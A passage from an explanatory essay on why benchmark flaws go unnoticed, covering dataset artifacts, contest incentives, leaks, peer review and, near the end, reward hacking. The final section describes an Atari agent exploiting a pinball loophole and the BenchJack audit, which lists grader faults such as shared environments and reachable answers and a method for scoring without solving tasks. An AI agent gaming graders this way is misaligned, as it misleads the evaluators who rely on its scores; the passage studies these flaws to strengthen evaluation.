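| SNLI, wording of hypotheses | 2015 | Unpublished student project | 2018 | Partial-input baseline | 3 years |
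| Story Cloze, style of endings | 2016 | – | 2017 | Partial-input baseline | 10 months |
| ISIC, surroundings of the lesion | 2016 | – | 2019 | Hiding the lesion | 3 years |
| MultiNLI, wording of hypotheses | 2017 | Known from SNLI | 2018 | Partial-input baseline | Months |
| ASVspoof 2017, digital silence | 2017 | Reports after the contest | 2018 | Adding silence to replays | About 1 year |
| Argument Reasoning, "not" and other words | 2018 | 2018, by the organizers | 2019 | Partial-input baseline and mirrored questions | 1 year |
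| ASVspoof 2017 corrected, clicks and silence | 2018 | Earlier work by the same group | 2020 | Listening, then removing and adding sounds | At most 2 years |
| ASVspoof 2019 replays, final silence | 2019 | – | 2019 | Comparing the start and end of recordings | Months |
| ASVspoof 2019 generated speech, length of silence | 2019 | 2019, in the other track | 2021 | Classifier given only the length of the silence | 2 years |
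| FakeAVCeleb, opening silence | 2021 | – | 2025 | Separating real from fake by silence alone | 4 years |
| SemEval 2024, line breaks and spaces | 2024 | – | 2026 | Classifier given only surface features | 2 years |
| COLING 2025, line breaks | 2025 | – | 2026 | Classifier given only surface features | 1 year |

Nine of the 17 lags are two years or less, and four are nine years or more. In three of the four longest cases, someone had to notice something in the raw material, such as a tag, a code or a familiar recording. Partial-input baselines exposed flaws sooner, perhaps because a researcher can run one without knowing what the cue is. But most of these baselines come from language research after 2016, when others in the field were already looking for such cues, so the method may not be the only reason for the shorter lags.

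A flaw could still affect results years after it was demonstrated. In November 2026, five years after Müller and colleagues had reported the problem in the 2019 ASVspoof data, Elabid and Arar were still writing about the data because researchers continue to use it as a benchmark. They built a small detector on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a speech model that other researchers had trained. When they trimmed the silences from only the test recordings, the EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

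The newer datasets in the table have shorter lags. The dates alone would produce some of this pattern, because a flaw found by 2026 in a 2024 dataset can have a lag of at most two years, though researchers may also be getting faster at finding flaws. For example, if flaws in 2024 datasets were equally likely to take any whole number of years from one to ten to find, their average lag would be 5.5 years, but the average for those found by 2026 would be only 1.5 years.

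The table leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered, which makes the typical lag look too short. It probably also favors famous cases, which makes the lag look too long, since a tag that everyone missed for nine years is more likely to be retold than a bug that somebody reported in a week. These cases don't show which effect is larger, so the middle value of two years is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. To get one, researchers would have to choose benchmarks without knowing whether they were flawed, and check them all. Poliak and colleagues came closest with their comparison of ten language inference datasets, but it covered only one kind of task and one kind of flaw.

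## Why did contestants seldom examine their own winning systems?

Contestants were well placed to find these flaws, since they had the data, a working system and usually weeks to study both. A few did. The Story Cloze winners explained their own shortcut, and a team that came third in one track of ASVspoof 2019 reported the silences in the other track. But more than 60 papers used the 2017 ASVspoof data without explaining why the detectors seemed to work. One likely reason is that contestants had little to gain by removing a flaw they found.

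### A game with two teams

Suppose two equally skilled teams enter the horse contest from the first section, and both know about the photographer's tag. Each can let its system use the tag or remove it, for example by painting over it in the training photos. The test photos carry the tag too, so a team that uses it beats a team that doesn't. If both teams make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. Winning is worth 10 units. A system that ignores the tag is worth another 2 units to its builders, because it will work better on other photos.

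| | Team 2 keeps the tag | Team 2 discards the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 keeps the tag | 5 each | Team 1 gets 10, Team 2 gets 2 |
| Team 1 discards the tag | Team 1 gets 2, Team 2 gets 10 | 7 each |

If Team 2 keeps the tag, Team 1 gets 5 by keeping it and 2 by discarding it. If Team 2 discards the tag, Team 1 gets 10 by keeping it and 7 by discarding it. Keeping the tag is better by 3 units either way, and the same is true for Team 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both teams keep the tag and get 5 each, although both would have got 7 if both had discarded it.

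A team does better to keep the cue if *d* × *V* > *g*, where *V* is the value of winning, *g* is the extra value of a system without the cue, and *d* is the amount by which the cue raises the team's chance of winning. In this example, *d* × *V* is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and *g* is 2, so both teams do better to keep it. If the cue raised the chance of winning by only 10 percentage points, *d* × *V* would be 1, and both teams would do better to discard it.

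In practice, teams often don't know about the cue. Suppose that looking for it takes 1 unit of work. If a team's system already relies on the cue, the team would keep using it anyway, so the work gains nothing. If the system doesn't use the cue yet, finding it is worth 3 units, more than the work of looking for it. A team that mainly wants to win should therefore search the data for cues its system has missed rather than investigate the ones its system has already learned.

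Disclosing a cue before the deadline also hurts a team in this game. A team can expect 10 units if it alone knows about the tag, 5 if it discloses the tag and its rival adopts it, and 7 if it discloses the tag and the organizers remove it from all the photos. After the deadline, disclosure no longer helps a rival win, but it makes the win less impressive because everyone learns that part of the score came from a tag.

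A team might still disclose the cue if it gets something in return, such as a paper about the flaw. The Story Cloze winners published one, so the disadvantages of disclosure don't always deter teams. Nobody can count the teams that found a cue and said nothing.

It is uncertain how much contestants care about winning. *Biomedical image analysis competitions* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 249 lead developers from 2021 medical-imaging contests before they knew their final ranks. Asked why they took part, 70% named knowledge exchange, 42% winning and 16% awards or prize money. People may prefer to give the nobler answer. But if most contestants really came to learn, *g* would be large for them, and they would have good reason to find out how their systems worked.

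### What papers reward

For academics, who made up 86% of those surveyed, much of the value of winning comes from publications and citations. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable.

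Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, building on past work in 88% and novelty in 77%. The papers seldom criticized the datasets of earlier work, and researchers reused the same datasets for years. Generalization appeared in 89%, but this usually meant that a method scored well on several samples, datasets or tasks. A team can meet that standard without checking whether its system relies on artifacts.

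These percentages count any mention, so they don't show how much each quality mattered. Birhane and colleagues also studied the most successful papers without comparing them with rejected or ignored ones. The figures therefore show what authors thought would impress their readers, which is only indirect evidence of what got papers accepted or cited.

A newer and much larger study had partly similar results. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision papers stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Emphasis on understanding a phenomenon or grounding work in theory, which counted as one of the ten values, grew in fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology.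 Word lists are a crude way to detect values, and when Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labeling, they found that it favored values that are easy to spot. Still, the two studies used very different methods, and both found an emphasis on performance and novelty.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe how this emphasis can affect papers, whose authors often change several things at once, report a better score, and never test which change produced it. The usual test is an ablation study, which removes one component at a time and measures the score again. In one case Lipton and Steinhardt cite, researchers found that a series of gains credited to new network designs had come from more careful tuning of the settings. With good tuning, a design from 1997 took the top score.

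Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that authors with strong results feel free to skip ablation studies, though they call this speculation. They also describe a case in which skipping them may have been justified. The paper on the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 combined several techniques without ablation studies, and some of the techniques later proved unnecessary. But its results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for the ablations might not have been worth it.

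An ablation study would often have missed an artifact anyway, because it shows which part of the *program* raised the score, and an artifact such as the tag is in the *data*. Removing a layer from a network might lower its score on horses without showing that the layer had been detecting a tag. The Story Cloze winners could see their shortcut in an ablation because they had put the style features in a separate component.

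### Lack of time and complicated systems

Contestants may also have lacked the time to examine their systems. In the medical-imaging survey, the median contestant spent 80 working hours developing a method and decided to submit only two and a half weeks before the deadline. 32% of contestants said they did not have enough time.

Eisenmann and colleagues also asked what had taken up most of the work before the decision to submit, and allowed up to three answers:

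| Activity | Share of contestants who named it |
|---|---|
| Developing the method | 73% |
| Running a baseline method | 46% |
| Analyzing the data and labels | 44% |
| Analyzing failures | 18% |
| Checking that the contest's design was reasonable | 15% |

Lack of time is consistent with the low figures at the bottom of the table, but it can't be the whole explanation, since about two thirds of contestants said they had enough time and many found time to analyze the data. People divide limited hours based on what they expect to gain, so lack of time is partly an effect of the incentive problem.

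Delay does hurt researchers when rivals are working on the same problem. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a study of more than 1,600 races to publish first in structural biology. Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years, but were only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. If machine learning is similar, delaying a few days for extra checks would be a risk worth worrying about, though seldom a disaster.

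Contests encourage complicated systems, which are harder to examine. The winning Netflix Prize entry, for example, contained 104 algorithms. *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke et al., 2023), a companion study of the same contests, warns that people can easily credit a win to the wrong component when a system has many interdependent parts. But half of the contestants had submitted a single model, and those who combined models typically used five.

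A team can also test a system for a suspected cue without understanding how the system works. It can erase the tag and run 104 algorithms as easily as one. Complexity better explains why teams missed flaws that nobody suspected, because finding those flaws requires working out what the system is responding to. For the PASCAL VOC horses, this required heat maps, which were not available for this kind of model in 2007.

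The companion study also found that highly ranked teams stood out for designing their methods around the contest's metric and analyzing the cases their systems got wrong. Analyzing errors could raise their scores, but it was unlikely to reveal that a system relied on the tag, because the tag mostly led to right answers. A team that studied only the horses its system had missed would have been looking mainly at untagged photos.

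### KDD Cup 2008

The 2008 KDD Cup, a data mining contest on breast cancer, shows how hard contestants could search when a discovery might help them win. Siemens, the organizer, provided data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked 102,294 suspicious regions in their X-ray images and described each region by 117 measurements, which Siemens did not explain. Contestants had to rank the regions of new patients by how likely they were to be cancerous.

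A team from IBM and Tel Aviv University won. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, their report on the win, list the discovery of information in the patient identification numbers first among the most important parts of their solution. These numbers should have been arbitrary, but they fell into groups with very different cancer rates:

| Patient number | Patients in the training data | Share with cancer |
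|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The team guessed that the groups came from different hospitals. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. The same pattern held in the test data, so the team gave its system the patient's group as an extra feature.

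The organizers plotted the share of cancer patients that a system found against its false alarms per image. The score was the area under this curve between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms, so a perfect score was 0.1. In the team's own trials, adding the patient group raised a simple model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, roughly equivalent to finding 88% of the cancer patients instead of 83%. The final entry scored 0.0933, and the runner-up scored 0.089.

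The gain from the patient group in those trials (0.0048) was slightly larger than the winning margin (0.0043), so without the cue the team might have roughly tied with the runner-up. The comparison is rough because the trials used a simpler model and different patients. Perlich and colleagues write that the cue had "some influence" on this task.

The patient numbers helped far more in a second task, which was to list as many healthy patients as possible. A single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. On the training data, the team's models without the patient numbers typically included a cancer patient within the first 200 names. With the numbers, they listed about 1,100 names before including one. The team submitted 1,020 names and won by a huge margin. A hospital could not have used this method, because a new patient's number would have been unrelated to her health.

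These contestants knew that the cue was useless in practice and used it anyway, much as the game would predict, but they then explained it after the contest. They presented the discovery as good data analysis and complained that careful exploration of data had become "something of a lost art" in their field. Explaining it does not seem to have hurt them. The introduction to Perlich's chapter *Lessons Learned from Data Competitions* calls her a famously successful contest winner and lists another KDD Cup win in 2009. Among data miners, finding a leak could add to a winner's reputation, which made it easier to be open about one.

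### Using a leak without knowing it

The IBM team suspected that its rivals had benefited too. It tested whether a model could identify a patient's group from the 117 measurements without her number. The team used only harmless regions, so that cancers could not reveal the group. It scored the model by AUC, the chance of ranking a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.865 for the group with the lowest patient numbers and 0.75 for the group with the highest.

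So the images contained traces of where or when the data were collected, perhaps because of differences in the machines. A system that never saw a patient number could still learn that one kind of image came from a group with more cancer. Perlich and colleagues concluded that all the contestants had probably benefited without knowing. The experiment shows that systems could learn this information from the images, but not how much the other entries used it.

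The same team won that year's INFORMS contest, where the task was to find cases of pneumonia in hospital records. In *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009), they explain how easily a contestant could have exploited a leak there by accident. The organizers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the records. If a pneumonia patient had no other illness, the remaining record was marked as medical but listed no condition. Any such record in the test data was certain to be a pneumonia case.

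One ordinary model used the number of conditions in a record as a numerical feature and had an AUC of 0.80. When the team treated each possible number as a separate category, the AUC rose to 0.88 because the model could now give "no conditions" its own weight. Contestants routinely make small changes like this, and one who didn't know about the deleted codes could have been delighted with the result. The leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, higher than the 0.83 that the runner-up's whole entry scored.

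Contestants hope for a high score, so when they get one, it looks like confirmation that the method works. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, quotes Liberman's description of repeated training and testing as an "addictive" gambling game. Campolo suggests that a benchmark's immediate, unambiguous feedback motivates researchers and ends arguments. He offers no measurements to support this hypothesis, but it would explain why someone might stop asking questions just when a score became suspiciously good. Rosset and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what a reasonable model should achieve and investigating any result far above it.

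Outside experts might have noticed what contestants missed, but only 22% of the teams in the medical-imaging survey included an expert in the medical problem. Ignorance is probably the best explanation in the case of the PASCAL VOC tag, since there is no sign that any contestant knew about it. But it is a poor explanation for why one team reported a perfect score on the original ASVspoof 2017 data after the problem with the digital zeros had become well known.

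### Searching for leaks to win

Besides KDD Cup 2008, *Leakage in data mining* (2012) points to controversies over two more contests, in 2010 and 2011. The 2011 contest asked teams to predict links in an anonymized social network. One team reached the top by finding the real network online and looking up many of the answers. Contestants call leaks "golden features", according to *Handling leakage*, part of a Packt guide to Kaggle.

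Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) review more than ten years of leaks in Kaggle contests in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They write that teams will exploit anything that helps them on the leaderboard, "knowingly or unknowingly". In one contest, the organizers added artificial alien signals to real recordings from a radio telescope. They processed the files class by class and forgot to reset the timestamps, so contestants could tell the classes apart from the timestamps alone. In an earthquake prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper that included summary statistics and a graph of the test data, and used it to improve their entries.

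Nearly all the authors worked for Kaggle, which has an interest in presenting its contests as rigorous. Their examples support the narrower claim that a large crowd of contestants can find very obscure leaks. But the list can only include leaks that somebody noticed. Contestants also had the most reason to search for information their systems were not already using, such as a file's date or a paper on the internet.

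The patient numbers in the KDD Cup were a cue of this kind. Rosset and colleagues point out that nobody would naturally use a patient number to detect cancer, so the team gained an advantage by examining it. In PASCAL VOC, the photographer's tag was already in the pixels. A contestant whose system had learned the tag would have gained no points by discovering it and would have lost some by removing it. Contestants looked for such cues when doing so could raise their scores, and that depended largely on the contest's design.

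## Why did organizers and reviewers seldom examine them either?

Organizers and reviewers were not competing, so they would not have lost points by finding a flaw. Some organizers did look for flaws. The PASCAL VOC organizers studied what the classifiers were learning, and the ASVspoof organizers hid altered recordings among the test data. But the way contests were usually run made such work difficult and gave reviewers little evidence to examine.

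### Answers without systems

In many contests the organizers never receive the winning system. The 2007 VOC contestants kept their systems and sent back a score for each test photo. In TREC, the yearly text-search campaign, teams similarly submit a ranked list of documents for each search request. This requires few resources from the organizers and lets companies take part without handing over their software. But an organizer who wonders whether the winner relies on a photographer's tag in the images can't erase the tag and run the system again.

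An organizer can still learn something about a system's strategy from its answers alone, either by comparing its scores on tagged and untagged photos or by putting altered examples into the test set, as ASVspoof did. Both methods work only if the organizer suspects the right cue, and the second requires suspecting it before the contest opens.

The code is also hard to get afterward. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, list the usual reasons for withholding it: nobody had time to tidy it up, the developer has left, or the company refuses to release it. They examined papers that five leading conferences accepted from 2021 to 2025. Only 40% to 50% had public code, depending on the conference, and the share fell at all five in 2025.

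### What an average hides

Contests usually rank systems by their average score over all the test examples, and very different results can produce the same average. *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) gives examples from TREC. In one campaign, the best score any system achieved on a topic ranged from almost perfect to barely 0.1 out of 1. In another, the Okapi system from City University, London, did best on 28 of the 50 topics when it used the full text of the request, on 13 when it used only the description, and on 9 when it used only the title. A team that looked only at the average would probably have chosen the full text and never examined the 22 topics on which a shorter version worked better.

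A technique that helps on half the topics and hurts on the other half leaves the average score unchanged. Harman and Buckley report that researchers saw this as a major reason TREC scores leveled off in the late 1990s, after roughly doubling in seven years. They write that most groups using one common technique had been "content to just optimize for maximum average performance."

Publishing the result for every example would help, but it would show only which examples a system got right, not how. For instance, a system that finds a horse in a tagged photo may have used either the horse or the tag.

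### Patterns across examples

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) recounts a medical case from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. A system seemed very good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive X-rays in its training data also showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and the system had learned to detect the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% once the researchers removed the X-rays with drains. A doctor checking one of those X-rays would have seen a collapsed lung, a correct label and a sensible treatment. To find the fault, someone had to compare how often drains appeared with and without the disease.

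Spot checks are a weak defense for the same reason. About 1% of the 2007 VOC photos carried the tag. A person who looked through 100 random photos would see one tagged photo on average and have about a 26% chance of seeing two or more. Among 100 *horse* photos, about 20 would be tagged, so even a small check might have exposed the tag if somebody had sorted the photos by class first.

Paullada and colleagues point out that many datasets are now too large for anyone to examine thoroughly. They describe one exception, Pipkin, who spent hundreds of hours watching every clip in a video dataset from MIT for an art project. Pipkin suggested that the people paid to label such collections may know the contents better than the curators do. But those labelers, like the VOC annotators, judge the examples one at a time.

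### The price of replacing a dataset

If an organizer finds a flaw and replaces the photos, a score of 80% on the new photos can't be compared with 75% on the old ones, because the new photos may be easier. The remedy is to run old systems on the new data, or new systems on the old data. Harman and Buckley could trace TREC's progress because successive versions of Cornell University's SMART system had run on the tasks of the first seven campaigns. An organizer who has only the contestants' answer files can't run their systems without their help.

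The more people use a dataset, the more comparisons are lost. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how heavily researchers rely on the same few datasets. They analyzed 26,691 papers from 133 "task communities", such as face recognition researchers, using data from Papers With Code, an online catalog of machine learning research.

Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community uses *n* datasets, and *xᵢ* is the number of times its papers use dataset *i*, then

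*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n* Σⱼ *xⱼ*)

The numerator adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice. Because *G* is too low when there are few datasets, Koch and colleagues multiplied it by *n*/(*n* − 1). The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one.

For example, if papers use five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times, the differences add up to 480. *G* is then 480 / (2 × 5 × 100) = 0.48, and the correction raises it to 0.48 × 5/4 = 0.60. The median community in 2020 also had a value of 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimate that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of the communities. Concentration rose more slowly in language research.

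The communities had alternatives. In the median community, 62.5% of the datasets had been created for its own task, yet papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks 57.8% of the time. Across the catalog, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. In AIhub's 2022 interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch gave a social reason: a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset, but a paper needs a widely recognized one to have legitimacy.

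This makes it hard to act on a known flaw. A researcher who switches to a repaired dataset has no published scores to compare with and must rerun the rival systems, many of which have no public code. Switching would take each researcher much less work if everyone did it together, so each has a reason to wait for the others. As a result, an old, flawed dataset can remain the standard even if most of its users would prefer a better one.

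Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated the use of datasets was but did not test this explanation, and Koch stressed in the interview that they had not shown any resulting harm. Concentration also has a benefit, because more people have a reason to check a popular dataset. Still, the explanation fits how long researchers kept using the 2007 VOC photos and the 2019 ASVspoof recordings.

Even withdrawing a dataset may not end its use. Duke University's collection of surveillance video went offline in June 2019 after press reports about privacy, but Peng found that copies were still circulating and scientists were still publishing with them (cited in Paullada and colleagues). A milder option is to keep the data public but discourage new work with it. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) cites a 1978 dataset of Boston house prices, which remains available mainly so that researchers can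 trace and reproduce old results. There is little settled practice for retiring datasets, and Luccioni, Corry and colleagues observe in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022) that the end of a dataset's life has received far less attention than its creation.

### What referees could check

Papers about winning systems usually go through peer review, where a few volunteers decide whether a conference should accept them. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, argue that these volunteers can't perform real quality control, because that would require reproducing the results and a reviewer has only a few hours. Reviewers therefore rely on shortcuts, and an easy one is to check whether the paper beats the state of the art, the best score published so far.

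Reviewers have some reason to rely on scores. Koch guessed in the interview that, for some tasks, perhaps five graduate students could read a paper, go through its code and judge the work in detail. Everyone else can at least understand a score. Koch and colleagues argue that benchmarks let the field rely less on slow methods of judgment such as peer review, and that this helped it move quickly. But a referee who accepts a paper because of its score adds no independent check on that score.

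Rogers and Augenstein wrote from experience and did not count how often reviewers behave this way. They also complain that reviewers routinely reject dataset papers simply because they don't present a new model. *LazyReview* (2025), a study of reviewers' shortcuts, includes a reminder that developing datasets is as important as modeling. If the complaint is right, researchers had less reason to repair a benchmark than to try to score well on it. The situation has improved somewhat since 2021, when the NeurIPS conference opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks.

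Hicsonmez and colleagues note that a methodological mistake, such as training on test data, can be invisible in the paper. Reading the code might reveal it, but most of the conferences they studied told reviewers that reading submitted code was optional. As a compromise, the researchers propose that authors submit their experiment logs and a script that recalculates the scores. Five experienced reviewers tried reviewing such material, and needed about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 minutes for a longer one.

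These checks could catch invented or miscalculated results, but a classifier that relied on the photographer's tag would pass them all, since its score was real. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that their log check does not fully prevent leakage. A referee would have to ask for a different experiment to catch an artifact, and would need some reason to think of that experiment.

Referees also review the papers that introduce benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. All of the papers had passed peer review, so referees had accepted nearly half of them without such evidence. The exact figures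 depend on the experts' judgment, and a second reading of 46 papers produced only moderate agreement. About four in ten benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, which can carry an old artifact into a new test.

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks. They cite Park and Jeoung's finding that documentation often explains at length how to use a dataset but leaves out its shortcomings. They also cite Reuel and colleagues, who studied 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. Eriksson and colleagues link such gaps to the low status of work on data. Because they deliberately collected criticism, their review is better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common they are.

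### The 2003 workshop

Researchers in text search made a serious attempt to overcome several of these obstacles in the summer of 2003. NIST, the agency that runs TREC, brought 28 people from 12 organizations to the MITRE Corporation for the six-week Reliable Information Access workshop. ARDA, a government body that funded research for the intelligence services, paid for it. Most of the graduate students stayed throughout, while the senior researchers generally attended for one to two weeks in total, spread over several trips. The groups had installed their systems at MITRE beforehand, so participants could change a system and run it again.

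For the main study, six systems each searched about 528,000 documents for 150 old TREC topics. The participants then examined one or two topics a day:

1. Each person or small team took one system and spent 60 to 90 minutes reading the documents it had wrongly returned or missed, and comparing its results with those of the other systems.
2. Everyone working on the topic discussed it for 20 to 30 minutes.
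3. A topic leader wrote a short report on why the systems had failed and what might have helped.

The first topic they chose, on in vitro fertilization, taught them little because every system had done well. After that they mostly picked topics with low average scores and large differences between systems. Each topic took 11 to 40 hours of work in total. They finished 45 topics in a little over 1,000 hours, about 22 hours each. At that rate, all 150 would have taken about 3,300 hours.

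On 39 of the 45 topics, nearly all the systems failed for the same reason, even though they returned different documents. The participants had expected different systems to fail for different reasons. On the topic about stolen or forged art, all the systems gave too little weight to the word "art". On the topic about research in Antarctica, almost none treated "Antarctic" as a form of "Antarctica". Harman and Buckley concluded that existing techniques could have improved the results considerably on well over half the topics, if a system could have identified which technique a topic needed.

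A second set of experiments studied a technique in which a system searches once, assumes that the top documents are relevant, adds words from them to the request, and searches again. This raised the average scores by 10% to 20% but hurt the results on some topics. The experiments also showed that agreement among the systems' rankings was a useful sign of how difficult a topic was. Of the 30 topics with the most agreement, 19 were among the 26 with the highest scores and none were among the 24 with the lowest.

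The workshop found something like the photographer's tag. One program used the known answers to build a nearly ideal list of search words for each topic. It often gave great weight to words that merely identified a document's source, such as "FT", which appeared in the headline of every *Financial Times* article. Relevant documents tended to come from particular sources, so the source was a clue to relevance. A separate study, *Error Analysis of Difficult Trec Topics* (2003), found the opposite effect, in which distracting parts of the collection lowered scores. Neither result shows that TREC contestants exploited a document's source.

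The workshop could easily miss flawed strategies because an artifact mostly produces successes, and the workshop concentrated on failures and covered only two of the 56 easiest topics. Its explanations were also tentative, since one person, Chris Buckley, sorted the failures into categories and there was little time to test the explanations by changing the systems. When participants blamed a failure on a missing or underweighted word, they could check their guess against the nearly ideal list, and surprisingly often the two did not match.

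The most likely reason such workshops did not become routine is that they were expensive and hard to organize. Harman and Buckley call the logistics "huge" and say that even with the systems installed in advance, something always needed changing. The money came from a program of summer workshops, not from TREC's regular work. Career concerns were another obstacle, since senior researchers had to give up weeks for a study that produced no winner, and the first widely published full papers about it did not appear until 2009. At a follow-up meeting in 2004, researchers suggested improvements, such as making the systems record data for failure analysis automatically.

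An easier response to the same problem did fit into the contest. *A Tale of Two Evaluations* (Harman, 2004) describes ROBUST, a separate competition at TREC 2003 that aimed to improve results on difficult topics. The organizers could run it with ordinary ranked lists, without installing anyone's system. It gave teams a reason to work on topics where poor results are hidden by an average score, but the organizers still could not tell from the lists why a system had succeeded or failed.

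## What changes when the flaw lies in the scoring software?

The scoring program in the horse contest correctly gave points for right answers, but the photographer's tag helped systems reach those answers for a bad reason. In other benchmarks, the scoring program itself is faulty, so a system can score points without doing the task at all.

In their 2019 study of the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues also describe an example of this, a neural network that learned to play the Atari game Pinball by trying to raise its score and did better than human players. A person plays pinball with the flippers, two small levers that knock the ball back up the table, and may also nudge the table a little. A real machine "tilts" after a few strong shoves, and the player loses the ball. The network first moved the ball into a scoring switch four times, which turned on a multiplier. It then nudged the simulated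 table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch forever, scoring each time. Its nudges never set off the game's tilt mechanism, and it never needed the flippers.

The researchers found this trick through heat maps of the game screen. Late in training, the heat gathered on a few high-scoring switches and disappeared from the flippers. This is odd for pinball, so they watched the games that produced these heat maps and saw the nudging. Anyone watching the screen could have seen it too, but someone who saw only the score had no reason to watch.

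Lapuschkin and colleagues call the tag a dataset artifact and the nudging a game loophole. The tag helps only with photos that carry it, so testing on photos from another source would expose it. Playing more games of Atari Pinball would not reveal the problem with nudging, because every copy of the program allows it. To expose the nudging, someone would have to change the program or try the strategy on a real table.

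It is also less obvious that the network did anything wrong. The researchers accept that nudging is rational for a player who only wants points. It is a flawed strategy only if the score is supposed to measure pinball skill.

### How an agent benchmark works

Today this problem mostly concerns AI agents, which are language models that can act on a computer, for example by running commands or editing files. An agent benchmark consists of a task, an environment in which the agent works, the tools it may use, and an automatic grader.

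SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of the bug and a copy of the project from before the fix. It can read and edit the files and run programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of tests are used for grading. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, to show that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent does not see the tests, and it gets the point only if all of them pass.

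Contestants in PASCAL VOC could only submit a list of scores for photos. An agent works inside a computer, sometimes the same one the grader later runs on, and may find the answer there or change something the grader relies on. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets the points without doing what the task was meant to require.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults behind reported cases of reward hacking into eight classes. The researchers then built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to search benchmarks for such faults, and ran it on ten popular ones. The last column of the table shows the number of benchmarks in which each kind of fault was one of the main reasons BenchJack could break the test. Some benchmarks are counted twice.

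| Fault | Meaning | Benchmarks (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Trust in unreliable results | The grader accepts results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solutions | 2 |
| Unsafe handling of answers | The grader runs text from the agent as if it were code | 2 |
| Loose matching | The grader accepts an answer that merely contains the right words | 1 |
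| Gaps in the scoring rules | A task counts as done without a proper check | 1 |
| Persuadable judge | The answer can influence an AI model that marks it | 0 |
| Unneeded permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | 0 |

BenchJack works in three stages:

1. Map how the benchmark runs, where the tasks and answers are, and where the agent's output reaches the grader.
2. Go through the eight classes of fault and record every instance, with the tasks it affects.
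3. Write a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving any task, and improve it until it works.

The program had to run each benchmark the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. It got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. It got less than 90% on AgentBench, because its tasks differ too much for one trick to work on all of them.

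BenchJack reported 219 flaws. This count is less reliable than the scores because an AI system found and classified the flaws, and many would be harmless on their own. Most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. A long list of small bugs therefore matters less than one mistake in how the grader is set up, which can let an agent cheat on every task. The audit shows that an agent could exploit such flaws, but not that any system on a leaderboard had done so.

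Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, the original tricks stopped working almost everywhere. But when BenchJack searched again, it often found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The researchers put those four through three rounds of repair and renewed attack. This brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

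SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, remained highly exploitable after their repairs. Wang and colleagues explain that a patch can't help much when the agent and the grader share an environment, because separating them requires redesigning the benchmark. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, which was among the four successes even though the audit lists poor isolation among its main faults. A rate of zero also means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. A better attacker might find some, and a low rate doesn't show whether the repaired grader still accepts every legitimate solution.

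### What agents do when a shortcut is open

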